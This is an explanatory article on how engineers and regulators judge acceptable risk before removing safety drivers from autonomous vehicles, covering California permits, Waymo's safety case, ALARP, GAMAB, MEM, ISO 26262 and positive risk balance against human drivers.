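# Risk acceptance frameworks for autonomous vehicles and the decision to remove the safety driver

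## What is decided when the safety driver is removed

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, without a human driver, within set limits. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. Companies that build these systems for taxis and trucks first test them on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who sits behind the wheel, watches both the road and the system, and takes over when the system errs. To run a driverless service, a company must eventually send the vehicle out without that person. It then accepts a risk that it cannot yet measure directly, because fatal crashes are too rare to count in testing. Risk acceptance frameworks are methods that engineers and regulators use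 to try to decide how much risk is tolerable and how much a company must know before it takes that risk.

Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a taxonomy from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. Up to Level 2, the technology assists a human who remains responsible for driving. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, it also handles its own failures, so nobody aboard has to be ready to take over.

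A Level 4 system drives without relying on a human to take over only inside its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Any claim about its safety applies only to that domain. A good record on dry suburban streets is weak evidence that it is safe on a foggy motorway, so a company that has removed the driver in one city faces much of the same decision again in the next.

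### From supervised testing to paid service

Developers usually test with a safety driver, then test without one, and then deploy commercially. California has made this order compulsory under rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and a company may apply for commercial deployment only after completing both phases. Light vehicles therefore need at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service, as the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. Members of the public may ride in test vehicles, but the company may not charge them.

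California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* requires a company applying to test without a driver to report its supervised miles in California, its system failures and hard-braking events from the past year, and its collisions. The company must also certify that the vehicle meets the description of Level 4 or 5 and can operate with nobody in the driver's seat. To extend a driverless permit to a new area or type of road, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a company must have driven at least 25,000 supervised miles throughout the operational design domain. The department can also reverse the driver's removal by requiring a test driver to be present under certain conditions.

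The third step is commercial driverless operation. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, calls this "rider-only" because the only people in the car are passengers.

### What changes when the driver leaves

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a Waymo paper (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), describes harm on the road as the end of a chain of events, adapted from several engineering standards. Suppose a parked van half hides a pedestrian and the ADS fails to slow down. The van is the triggering condition, and the failure to slow down is the hazardous behaviour. Harm occurs only if the pedestrian steps out, a link engineers call exposure, and nobody brakes or jumps clear in time. The standards call this last link controllability and define it by the timely reactions of the people involved.

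A safety driver works at this last link. While the driver is aboard, many of the system's errors end in a logged takeover. Once the driver is removed, only the pedestrian, another motorist or the ADS itself can stop those errors from leading to harm. When Favarò and her co-authors described the chain, standards writers were still discussing how much credit the ADS should get for averting harm in a situation it helped to create.

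*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) observes that makers of driver-assistance features never had to state how much risk they found acceptable. As long as a person could overrule the feature, that person's ability to drive stood in for the accepted level of risk. A driverless vehicle has no such stand-in, so somebody has to state the acceptable level in words or numbers.

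During supervised testing, the safety driver takes over when the automation cannot go on. A driverless vehicle must instead reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly thirty reasons why an automated private car might have to do so, including failed sensors, lost radio contact, flash ice, fog banks and roadworks with temporary signals. They stress that this state carries the least risk available in the situation, which may still be considerable, as when a car stops just past a bend on a fast road.

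Waymo treats improper stops as a hazard in their own right. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's release criteria, which include target rates for improper stops and for "strandings", after which staff have to retrieve the vehicle. The assessment separately examines stops near high-speed routes and estimates how much the vehicle's stopping and slowing add to collisions. A system that stopped whenever it was uncertain would fail these criteria, even though it would rarely hit anything at speed.

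### Remote assistance

Most driverless services have staff who support the vehicles remotely, but these staff usually do not take over the safety driver's role. California defines a remote assistant as someone who gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and who may set it a new goal. Only a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, as a safety driver does.

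Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. At one agent for roughly 43 vehicles, they cannot watch every car continuously and be ready to brake. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told US Senator Ed Markey it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. As an exception, Waymo said some staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a lane, but that this had so far happened only in training.

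These figures and assurances come from Waymo itself. Senator Markey questioned seven operators, and all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle cast doubt on this claim. Markey's inquiry also found that the communication delay between vehicle and assistant varied by company, and that each company decides for itself how much delay is unsafe.

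Remote assistance is difficult even for a good operator. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors when they switch abruptly from monotony to a demanding problem, perhaps while responsible for several vehicles and with incomplete data from each. Remote assistance helps a stuck vehicle move again and adds a modest risk of bad advice, but it offers very little protection against a mistake that leads to a collision within two seconds.

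### Risk, and how much of it is acceptable

Safety engineers use some everyday words in a narrow sense. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tendency to pass cyclists too closely. In the automotive standards, harm chiefly means physical injury, though some people would also count property damage. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so frequent scrapes and a very rare fatal crash may both deserve attention. Residual risk is what remains after all safety measures are in place. It never falls to zero, and whoever approves the operation accepts it, as the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy states in *Risk acceptance*.

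The standards therefore define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in cars, defines a risk as unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Regulators use the phrase too. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation requiring manufacturers to show that their driverless systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). California applies a similar test when it refuses or revokes permits, and Covington notes that the state's regulations do not define the term.

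Engineers also use ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A dead camera is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. But if a camera works to specification and its images in low sun still give the software too little information to recognise a pedestrian, ISO 21448 calls this a functional insufficiency. Such weaknesses matter especially when the safety driver is removed, because the system may give no fault warning and there is no longer a human at the wheel who might have seen the pedestrian.

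ISO 21448 distinguishes between a risk acceptance criterion and a validation target, which people often confuse. The criterion sets how much residual risk is acceptable, and the target sets how much evidence is needed to show that the criterion is met. In a hypothetical example, the criterion might be that the vehicle cause no more than one injury crash per million miles in its ODD. The validation target might be three million miles in the same ODD without an injury crash. The target needs to be more than one million miles because a single million without an injury crash could easily be luck.

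European Union rules, which Salem and colleagues quote, require the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria first and then derive the validation targets from them. If a company instead started from the number of test miles it could afford, it would have to choose a criterion that those miles could support.

Working in the proper order can still produce absurd targets. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (SOTIF is the subject of ISO 21448) criticizes criteria as strict as one incident in a trillion hours or miles, with targets of around ten trillion miles. At the pace Waymo reported in February 2026, its fleet would need about 48,000 years to drive that far. The paper attributes such figures partly to analysts overlooking the ODD, the vehicle's lifetime and its average mileage. Better inputs may well reduce the target, but the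 rarer the harm a criterion allows, the more driving it takes to show that the vehicle meets it.

### A criterion, evidence and a rule

The decision to remove the driver has three parts, and disputes about it often go astray because the parties are arguing about different ones.

The first decision is which criterion for acceptable risk to use. Test data cannot settle this, because it is a judgement about what risks people may impose on one another. Other industries offer candidates, such as the ALARP principle, under which an operator reduces risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Many developers prefer a comparison with human drivers. There is no agreed numerical threshold. Favarò, Schnelle and their co-authors deliberately leave quantitative benchmarks out of their release criteria and write that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum values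 once they have settled which measures to use.

The second part is evidence about the specific vehicle, software and operational design domain (ODD). It comes from simulation, closed tracks, public roads and engineering analysis, and is hard to combine. Waymo's reviewers work through twelve separate criteria, and the company considers it unachievable at present to add up all the risks into a single number.

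The decision also requires a rule for acting on incomplete evidence, because the evidence is always incomplete before a first launch. Two companies could have the same criterion and identical data, yet one might launch with ten cars at night while the other waited another year. Both could be right about the facts but differ in how they weigh the chance of releasing an unsafe vehicle against the harm of delaying a safe one. California's requirement of 50,000 miles per phase is part of such a rule. It is an entry condition, which the state combines with a written safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The state has not derived the figure from any published level of acceptable risk, and 50,000 miles are too few to estimate a fatal crash rate.

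A rule of this kind matters partly because a company must decide whether to remove the safety driver before the evidence is complete. Favarò and colleagues distinguish estimates made before deployment from later observations, which may or may not confirm them. While a safety driver is aboard, every takeover interrupts an event, so nobody sees how it would have ended. Engineers can simulate the rest of the event, but the result is only as good as the simulation. A low crash count in supervised testing also reflects both the skill of the ADS and the vigilance of the driver, and the count alone does not show how much each contributed.

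Miles driven with nobody at the wheel avoid this mixture and are the best evidence of how safely the vehicle drives alone. But a company can collect them on public roads only after removing the safety driver. California's middle stage reduces the problem by requiring 50,000 such miles before the company may charge a fare. Even so, from the first of those miles, other road users share the road with a vehicle whose mistakes no one aboard will correct.

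## Acceptance principles from railways, industry and functional safety

Mines, railways and chemical plants exposed people to a risk of death long before automated cars did, and their regulators had to decide when that risk was low enough. Engineers who work on automated driving have borrowed three of the resulting principles: ALARP from British law, GAMAB from French railways and MEM from German railways. All three appear in an annex to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), a draft of the second part of the European railway standard EN 50126. The annex is only guidance, and the standard sets no numerical targets for particular railways. Under the draft, the railway operator has the main responsibility for assessing the risk and choosing the criterion, and the equipment supplier then shows that the product meets the resulting requirements. A robotaxi company that develops the driving system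 and also runs the service has both responsibilities.

### ALARP and the cost of a safety measure

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Its key legal case concerns a Mr Edwards, who died when a section of underground roadway collapsed onto him in a British coal mine. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, his widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the road would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave the owner an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

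In the 1949 Court of Appeal case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, with the risk insignificant in comparison. The owner must therefore still take a measure when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

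Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes this passage as its definition in *ALARP "at a glance"*. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little further guidance. Critics question how far the case should be relied on. The trade magazine SHP points out in *Legislation and proportionality* that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 act that governs workplace safety today. SHP also reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test in the later case of Baker.

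To apply the test, a company needs estimates of the risk with and without the measure, the cost of the measure, and a value for the harm it averts. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, a figure derived from the appraisal of road schemes, and thought higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. The test determines which measures the company must take but does not set a maximum level of risk.

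Keeping the safety driver is a safety measure, so a company can apply the same test to it. Suppose a driver costs £20 an hour and the vehicle averages 20 mph. Driving 100 million miles would then take five million hours and cost £100 million in drivers. The judgment sets no figure for "gross" disproportion, but suppose it means a cost of more than ten times the benefit. At £1 million per death, the company could remove the driver once the driver was preventing fewer than ten deaths over that distance. Ten deaths per 100 million miles is about nine times the US average of 1.09 that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used in a 2016 study. Counting injuries and updating the 2001 value would make the test stricter. Even so, a test that only compares costs and benefits can permit a very dangerous vehicle if making it safe is expensive enough.

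### The British bands of tolerable risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets an upper limit on risk because cost-benefit criteria alone do not provide one. It divides risks into three bands. In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in rare circumstances. In the middle band, it is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom band, it is "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually ask for further reduction unless a reasonably practicable measure was available.

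HSE draws the upper line for risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for the public, who may have to bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. The lower line is 1 in a million per year for both groups. For major industrial sites, HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

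HSE calls these figures guidelines and writes that the upper limits "rarely bite". It first proposed them for nuclear power stations, and most British industries keep risks well below them. A later account of nuclear risk, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, cautions that the same limits do not apply to every industry. Many companies use them as targets anyway. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice.

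HSE does not treat a low average risk as sufficient either. In the late 1990s the annual risk of dying from the use of gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk than the average. A robotaxi fleet could likewise have a low average risk while most of that risk fell on one group, such as wheelchair users.

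For most hazards, HSE expects operators to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk and however briefly people are exposed. A machine needs its guard even if someone will use it for only a few minutes. By the same reasoning, a company could not skip an accepted precaution just because its pilot fleet was small. But HSE concedes that good practice may not exist yet for a new hazard, and much of what an ADS does is new. Somebody then has to estimate the risk. HSE warns that too small a sample can mislead, that changing technology undermines the assumption of a constant accident rate, and that a lack of evidence of risk does not prove that the risk is absent. These warnings apply closely to test driving.

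ALARP can also require an ADS to be safer than a human driver. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car supplier Bosch, argues that matching the accident statistics of average drivers may not be enough if good engineering practice could have made the ADS much safer, because the company has a duty to minimise avoidable risks. ALARP could therefore permit a vehicle that is less safe than a human driver or rule out one that is safer, depending on the cost of further improvement.

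### GAMAB and the system being replaced

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. (The railway draft uses the variant GAME, "at least equivalent".) The old system's safety record is compared with an estimate for the new one in the same unit, and the old system's rate is the maximum allowed. Because the comparison is overall, a new signalling system may handle one hazard worse than its predecessor if improvements elsewhere make up for it.

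This avoids having to put a price on a life or agree on a tolerable number of deaths, as long as the old system was acceptable. According to *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), the European Union's compulsory method for assessing changes to railways is based on the same premise, that the current situation is safe. Under this method, a company can show that a change is acceptable by following codes of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

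Similarly, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the first EU railway targets should keep current safety performance from falling in any member state and should be based partly on existing performance. Performance varied between countries, so the reference values did too. For people who are not passengers, staff, level-crossing users or trespassers, Slovenia's value is about six times that of the Czech Republic. A criterion of "no worse than now" can therefore allow very different risks from one country to another.

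The premise that the current situation is safe is hard to defend for road traffic. It is also unclear what an ADS replaces. Burton notes that one could treat the average human driver as the old system, but could equally argue that an ADS is a fundamentally new technology that replaces no earlier system. If the human driver is the reference, GAMAB comes close to positive risk balance, the criterion that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving would.

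A system can also pass GAMAB while putting some people at greater risk. Burton imagines an ADS that is more likely than a human driver to misclassify highway construction workers and hit them. These collisions would be rare because most miles of highway have no workers on them, and the system could easily offset them by avoiding other crashes, so it would pass GAMAB. Burton doubts that a court or the public would tolerate it, and he is probably right, since the workers would bear extra risk so that other people could be safer.

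### MEM and the conversion to miles

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the risk to each individual, and applying it does not require an earlier system for comparison or a price for safety. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. The usual derivation puts this rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people per year. A new technical system may add no more than one-twentieth of that to anyone's risk, or 1 death per 100,000 people per year.

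Crash statistics count deaths per mile, so the limit needs converting before anyone can compare it with them. Suppose a person rides in driverless cars for 500 hours a year at an average of 30 mph. That is 15,000 miles. Dividing 1 in 100,000 by 15,000 gives about 0.07 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly one-sixteenth of the US rate of 1.09. The same conversion works for HSE's limits:

| Criterion | One person's risk of death per year | Deaths per 100 million miles, for 15,000 miles a year |
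|---|---|---|
| US average in RAND's 2016 study | about 1 in 6,100 | 1.09 |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.67 |
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 0.067 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" line | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0067 |

On these figures, ordinary American driving would fall in HSE's unacceptable band. But the conversion depends heavily on several premises. If the person rides for only 100 hours a year, the limit rises to 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, even though the car is the same. If two people always ride together, the car can have 0.13 occupant deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and still meet MEM for each of them, because every mile exposes two people. A robotaxi driving to a pickup carries no passengers, but those miles still count in a rate per vehicle mile.

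The US rate also includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who are not part of the calculation for the passenger. Their risk depends on how many driverless cars pass them, not on how far they ride. Their average annual risk is the number of deaths among them per vehicle mile, multiplied by the miles the whole fleet drives in a year and divided by the number of people exposed.

This is why a risk per person and a rate per vehicle mile can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose ten driverless cars each drive 50,000 miles a year in a city of a million people, and together kill one pedestrian a year. The average resident's risk is 1 in a million a year, a tenth of what MEM allows. Yet one death in 500,000 miles is 200 deaths per 100 million miles, about 180 times the US rate. If the fleet grew to 10,000 cars and each became 50 times safer per mile, it would kill 20 people a year,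 and the average resident's risk of 1 in 50,000 would exceed the MEM limit.

MEM alone is therefore a poor test for removing the safety driver, because the first driverless fleets are small and almost any vehicle could pass when the risk is averaged over a city. Calculating the risk for people who live along the routes would help, but a company would still need a per-mile criterion.

### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

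Car engineers have mostly managed risk without numbers like these. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, they rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure, rated from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly everyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where many people could not. Each scale also has a zero for cases that need no further rating.

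The sum of the three ratings in effect determines an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Higher levels require more demanding design and testing measures. The target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at ASIL C.

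A fault that makes a car drift out of its lane at speed could be fatal (S3), and the car is often in traffic (E4). If nearly every driver would notice the drift and steer back, controllability is C1, the three ratings total 8 and the fault needs ASIL B. With nobody at the wheel, engineers can no longer count on a driver to correct the drift, so controllability becomes C3 and the same fault needs ASIL D, even though it is no more frequent or severe.

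A motorist in the next lane might still swerve out of the way, but this is much weaker protection than a driver with hands on the wheel. A company would find it hard to justify a lower rating on that basis.

Raising every affected hazard to ASIL D would not settle whether the vehicle is safe enough. Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 gives neither the acceptance criteria behind its levels nor the amount by which each level reduces risk. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, treats how much a safety function reduces risk separately from how reliably the function works, while ISO 26262 merges the two into one rating. The single rating worked for driver assistance but is less helpful for a new technology, where nobody yet knows which measures are sufficient. The ratings cover faults, whereas a safety driver corrects mistakes by equipment that is working as designed. ISO 21448 covers those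 mistakes but, according to Salem and colleagues, mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk.

### Principles that disagree

A company can choose among criteria that differ by a factor of more than 100. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), an engineering report for the UK's Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, would allow this choice. It rejects a universal numerical threshold and proposes that manufacturers justify each deployment case by case, using ALARP, GAMAB, positive risk balance or a comparison with an average or "competent and careful" driver. This flexibility makes sense while the technology is changing quickly, but it gives the regulator the difficult task of judging whether the manufacturer chose a principle because it suits the vehicle or because the vehicle passes it.

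*What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, makes the more basic objection that all these principles accept some rate of critical events, which it argues is inconsistent with the field record of mature safety-critical systems in cars. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars and each uses the feature for 1,000 hours over its life, the fleet will use it for 100 million hours. At a rate of one death per billion hours, which looks tiny to an individual driver, the expected number of deaths across the fleet is 0.1, so there is roughly a 10% chance of at least one. With a million cars, the chance rises to about 63%.

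Fraunhofer proposes a criterion of "effectively no fleet incidents", under which a critical event should be so improbable that nobody expects one during the product's lifetime. To apply it, engineers count violations of safety goals rather than injuries, and weight each violation by how critical it is. Safety goals are the top-level requirements written for each hazard under ISO 26262. In the simplest version, a violation at ASIL D counts fully and each level below it counts a tenth as much. Fraunhofer admits that this is crude, partly because ASIL ratings tend to assume the worst case and do not reflect hazards that arise without a fault. It allows finer weights based on expert judgement, but concedes that the method may be unusable where experts have no reasonable basis for choosing them.

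The arithmetic is right, and it shows something that can't be seen in a rate per mile or per hour. But the comparison with mature systems is less convincing for driverless vehicles. Many of those systems have a driver who can overrule them, so their good record partly reflects the driver's corrections. An ADS also has to handle all of driving, including other people's mistakes, a far larger task than steering assistance.

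The criterion also becomes stricter as the fleet grows. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives a billion miles over its lifetime, which would take about five years at the pace Waymo reported in February 2026, and the company wants at most a 1% chance of causing a death. Its vehicles would have to cause no more than 0.001 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a thousandth of the US average. A defender of the older principles could reply that human drivers, at the average rate, would kill about 11 people over the same distance, so holding back a fleet that would kill one would lead to more deaths. Fraunhofer's proposal is more persuasive for individual faults that engineers can design out than as a condition for allowing driverless cars at all.

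### Risk budgets by severity

All the numbers so far concern deaths, although minor injuries are far more common and easier to count. A quantitative risk budget sets a separate maximum rate for each class of harm, such as property damage, minor injury, serious injury and death. MEM has a simple version of this, usually stated as allowing ten times as many serious injuries as deaths and a hundred times as many minor injuries.

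Separate budgets for serious and minor injuries matter because a vehicle often has to trade one kind of harm against another. Suppose a car that brakes gently for pedestrians causes one serious injury and two minor ones per ten million miles. If it brakes harder, it causes 0.3 serious injuries but five minor ones, because cars behind run into it more often. A company that counted all injuries alike would choose gentle braking, with 3 injuries instead of 5.3. With separate budgets of 0.5 serious injuries and six minor ones over the same distance, only the harder braking would pass.

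*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) applies such budgets to decisions the vehicle makes on the road, such as how fast to approach a parked van. The framework limits the manoeuvres the vehicle may plan, based on the ADS's capabilities, the conditions outside and statistics about how other people behave. In simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian with another vehicle following behind, acceptance criteria with several levels of injury improved safety.

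Somebody still has to choose the budgets, and an overall budget for serious injuries would protect Burton's construction workers no better than GAMAB does. A company could set a separate budget for roadworkers, but the more finely it divides the harm, the fewer events it will have in each class to check whether the vehicle stays within the limit.

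## Being safer than a human driver as the criterion

When developers argue for driverless cars in public, they rely on positive risk balance more than on any other criterion. It is in effect GAMAB with the human driver as the old system. Let *H*(ADS) be the expected harm per mile when the ADS drives, and *H*(human) the expected harm per mile if people had driven the same trips. The balance is positive when *H*(ADS) < *H*(human). Nobody can observe *H*(human), because people did not drive those trips, so a company has to estimate it from crashes that human drivers had on other trips.

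### The German Ethics Commission

The criterion became prominent through a report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel that Germany's transport minister had appointed the year before. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, philosophers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national motoring club and consumer federation. Under the second of the report's 20 rules, the state may license an automated system only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

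The Commission made less harm than human driving a minimum requirement, though people often cite this rule as if that were enough. Its third rule comes closer to treating a positive balance of risks as sufficient, because it allows automated driving to go ahead despite residual risks if the balance is positive. But it covers only risks that are technologically unavoidable, so a company that could easily remove a danger to cyclists could not use it to excuse leaving the danger in place. The criterion is that automated driving "promises" less harm, so somebody has to defend a forecast before the vehicles are on the road.

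The Commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. It was willing to consider programming that reduces the number of people hurt in unavoidable crashes, provided this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who those few will be. The same reasoning supports a driverless fleet only if nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed by the added risks, so it doesn't apply if pedestrians will predictably be worse off and passengers better off.

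Later versions of the criterion vary. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines it as being no less safe than a human driver, so a vehicle that is only as safe as a human would meet it. The contents list of ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving, places a "quantitative risk balance" under example solutions rather than requirements.

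### Which human, which harms and which roads

Crash statistics average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Suppose drunk drivers cover 3% of miles and cause 30% of deaths. Without them, 70% of the deaths remain over 97% of the miles, so the death rate for sober drivers is 28% below the overall average. An ADS that was 20% safer than the average driver would then be more dangerous than the average sober driver.

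Koopman and Widen treat whether to exclude drunk drivers from the human average as a policy decision, and there is a case for either choice. If robotaxis mostly replace trips that people would have driven themselves, some of those people would have been drunk, so the average that includes drunk drivers is the fair comparison. If robotaxis mostly replace taxis, the passenger would otherwise have had a sober professional driver, which supports excluding drunk drivers.

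The "competent and careful" driver benchmark is a standard of conduct that no group of drivers meets all the time, so it has no recorded crash rate. Engineers can apply it by asking how such a driver would respond in a particular situation, much as they use models of an attentive driver in scenario tests. This can show, for example, that the ADS should have braked earlier, but it cannot establish how many deaths per mile are acceptable.

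The comparison also depends on the human's car. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, a new automated car on empty streets in fair weather is compared with an average driver in a 12-year-old car who also has to drive through snow. They call a related problem a "risk subsidy". Suppose every automated car has automatic emergency braking, most other cars do not, and the automated fleet has 10% fewer deaths. The braking could account for all of the improvement while the automation made the car less safe. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, even though their cars did much better than the national fleet. Comparing the ADS with people driving equally modern cars would expose such a subsidy.

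Someone must also decide which harms to count and how to weight them. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, assume that each level of severity is ten times worse than the one below, and note that there is no standard way of weighting them. Suppose that over some distance human drivers cause one death, ten serious injuries and 100 minor ones. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, each class contributes 100 points, for a total of 300. An ADS that doubled deaths and halved all other injuries would also score 300. If a death counted for only 50 points, the same ADS would score 200 against 250 for human drivers, and so count as safer. Few people would accept twice as many deaths because of that calculation, which is a good reason to report deaths separately.

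The choice of roads can matter even more. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road, highways outside the Interstate system, is about five times the rate on its safest, the Turnpike. A company could therefore beat the state average by a wide margin by driving only on the Turnpike.

### How large a margin people want

A positive balance could mean any improvement at all, which some people would accept. A 2017 RAND report popularised the idea of releasing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Surveys suggest that the public wants a much larger improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu, Yang and Xu that found a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver to be tolerable, and one a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

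These multiples imply very different death rates for a large fleet. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at one death per 74 million miles. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, average human driving would lead to a death about every 18 weeks. A fleet four to five times as safe would have one every 17 to 21 months, and a fleet a hundred times as safe would have one every 36 years.

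The survey is weak evidence for any exact figure. It predates most of today's robotaxi services, and people who have since ridden in driverless cars or shared a street with them may answer differently. It is also hard to say how many times safer a car should be without knowing roughly how dangerous ordinary driving is. Koopman and Widen conclude only that it is unclear whether the public would accept a modest improvement.

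Older research on other hazards helps explain why people might demand a large margin. Junietz and colleagues summarise work by Fritzsche, who found that people accept almost any risk in activities they choose, such as climbing or motorcycling. At work, they accept a risk of death of around 1 in 100,000 per year. The accepted risk falls to about 1 in 1 million for risks people do not choose, such as a train crash, and to about 1 in 10 million for large technologies such as nuclear power.

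A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride and benefits from it, but a pedestrian on the same street doesn't choose to be exposed to the risk. Junietz and colleagues therefore argue that the acceptable risk differs for users, other road users and society as a whole. On this view, the safety margin over human drivers should be larger for people outside the car, so a single multiple of human safety is the wrong criterion. They also warn that the public may reject a vehicle even if its estimated risk is acceptable. If a fatal crash happened by chance in the first days of service, public acceptance would depend heavily on how the media covered it.

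### Building a human benchmark

Suppose a company wants a benchmark for an ADS that will drive passenger cars on German motorways at up to 130 km/h. It starts with the police-recorded crashes on those roads and keeps those involving at least one passenger car. German statistics classify a crash by its worst injury, so one that kills a motorcyclist counts as fatal even if the people in the car are unhurt.

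The company then needs the distance that passenger cars drove. For 2015 to 2019, the latest direct estimate of their motorway mileage was from 2014, so analysts have to scale it up using the growth in traffic of all kinds. Any error in that distance also affects the benchmark. The result is one fatal crash for every 591 to 782 million kilometres, depending on the year. A company that used the best year would face a target 32% stricter than one that used the worst. Averaging several years helps, and a cautious company could add two standard deviations so that it does not pass just because the estimate is too low.

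When human crash data are matched to the ODD, some crashes outside it may still belong in the comparison. An ADS that never exceeds 130 km/h cannot crash at 180 km/h, so there is an argument for counting such crashes among the harm it prevents. But a speed limiter on a human-driven car would prevent them too, so counting them looks like another risk subsidy. Crashes in heavy snow should be left out if the ADS does not drive in snow, but national statistics often lack the detail needed to identify them.

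Within a city, the company also has to compare its cars with people driving in the same places. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles on quiet streets and six downtown, and drive three-quarters of their miles on quiet streets. Their city average is three. If robotaxis drive three-quarters of their miles downtown, the human rate for that mix of streets is five. A robotaxi fleet with four injury crashes per million miles would be worse than the city average but better than people driving in the same places.

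Police records of less serious crashes are incomplete because many drivers exchange details and leave. An ADS company has detailed logs, and the US regulator requires it to report crashes. To make the two comparable, analysts divide the police-reported human crash rate by the share of crashes that reach the police. This doubles the human rate if half of crashes go unreported and multiplies it by 2.5 if 60% do. A modest disagreement about unreported crashes can therefore change the benchmark by a quarter, and a higher estimate always favours the ADS. Comparing only police-reported crashes on both sides avoids the correction, but people may be more likely to call the police after a collision with an empty car. Fatal crashes need little correction because very few go unrecorded.

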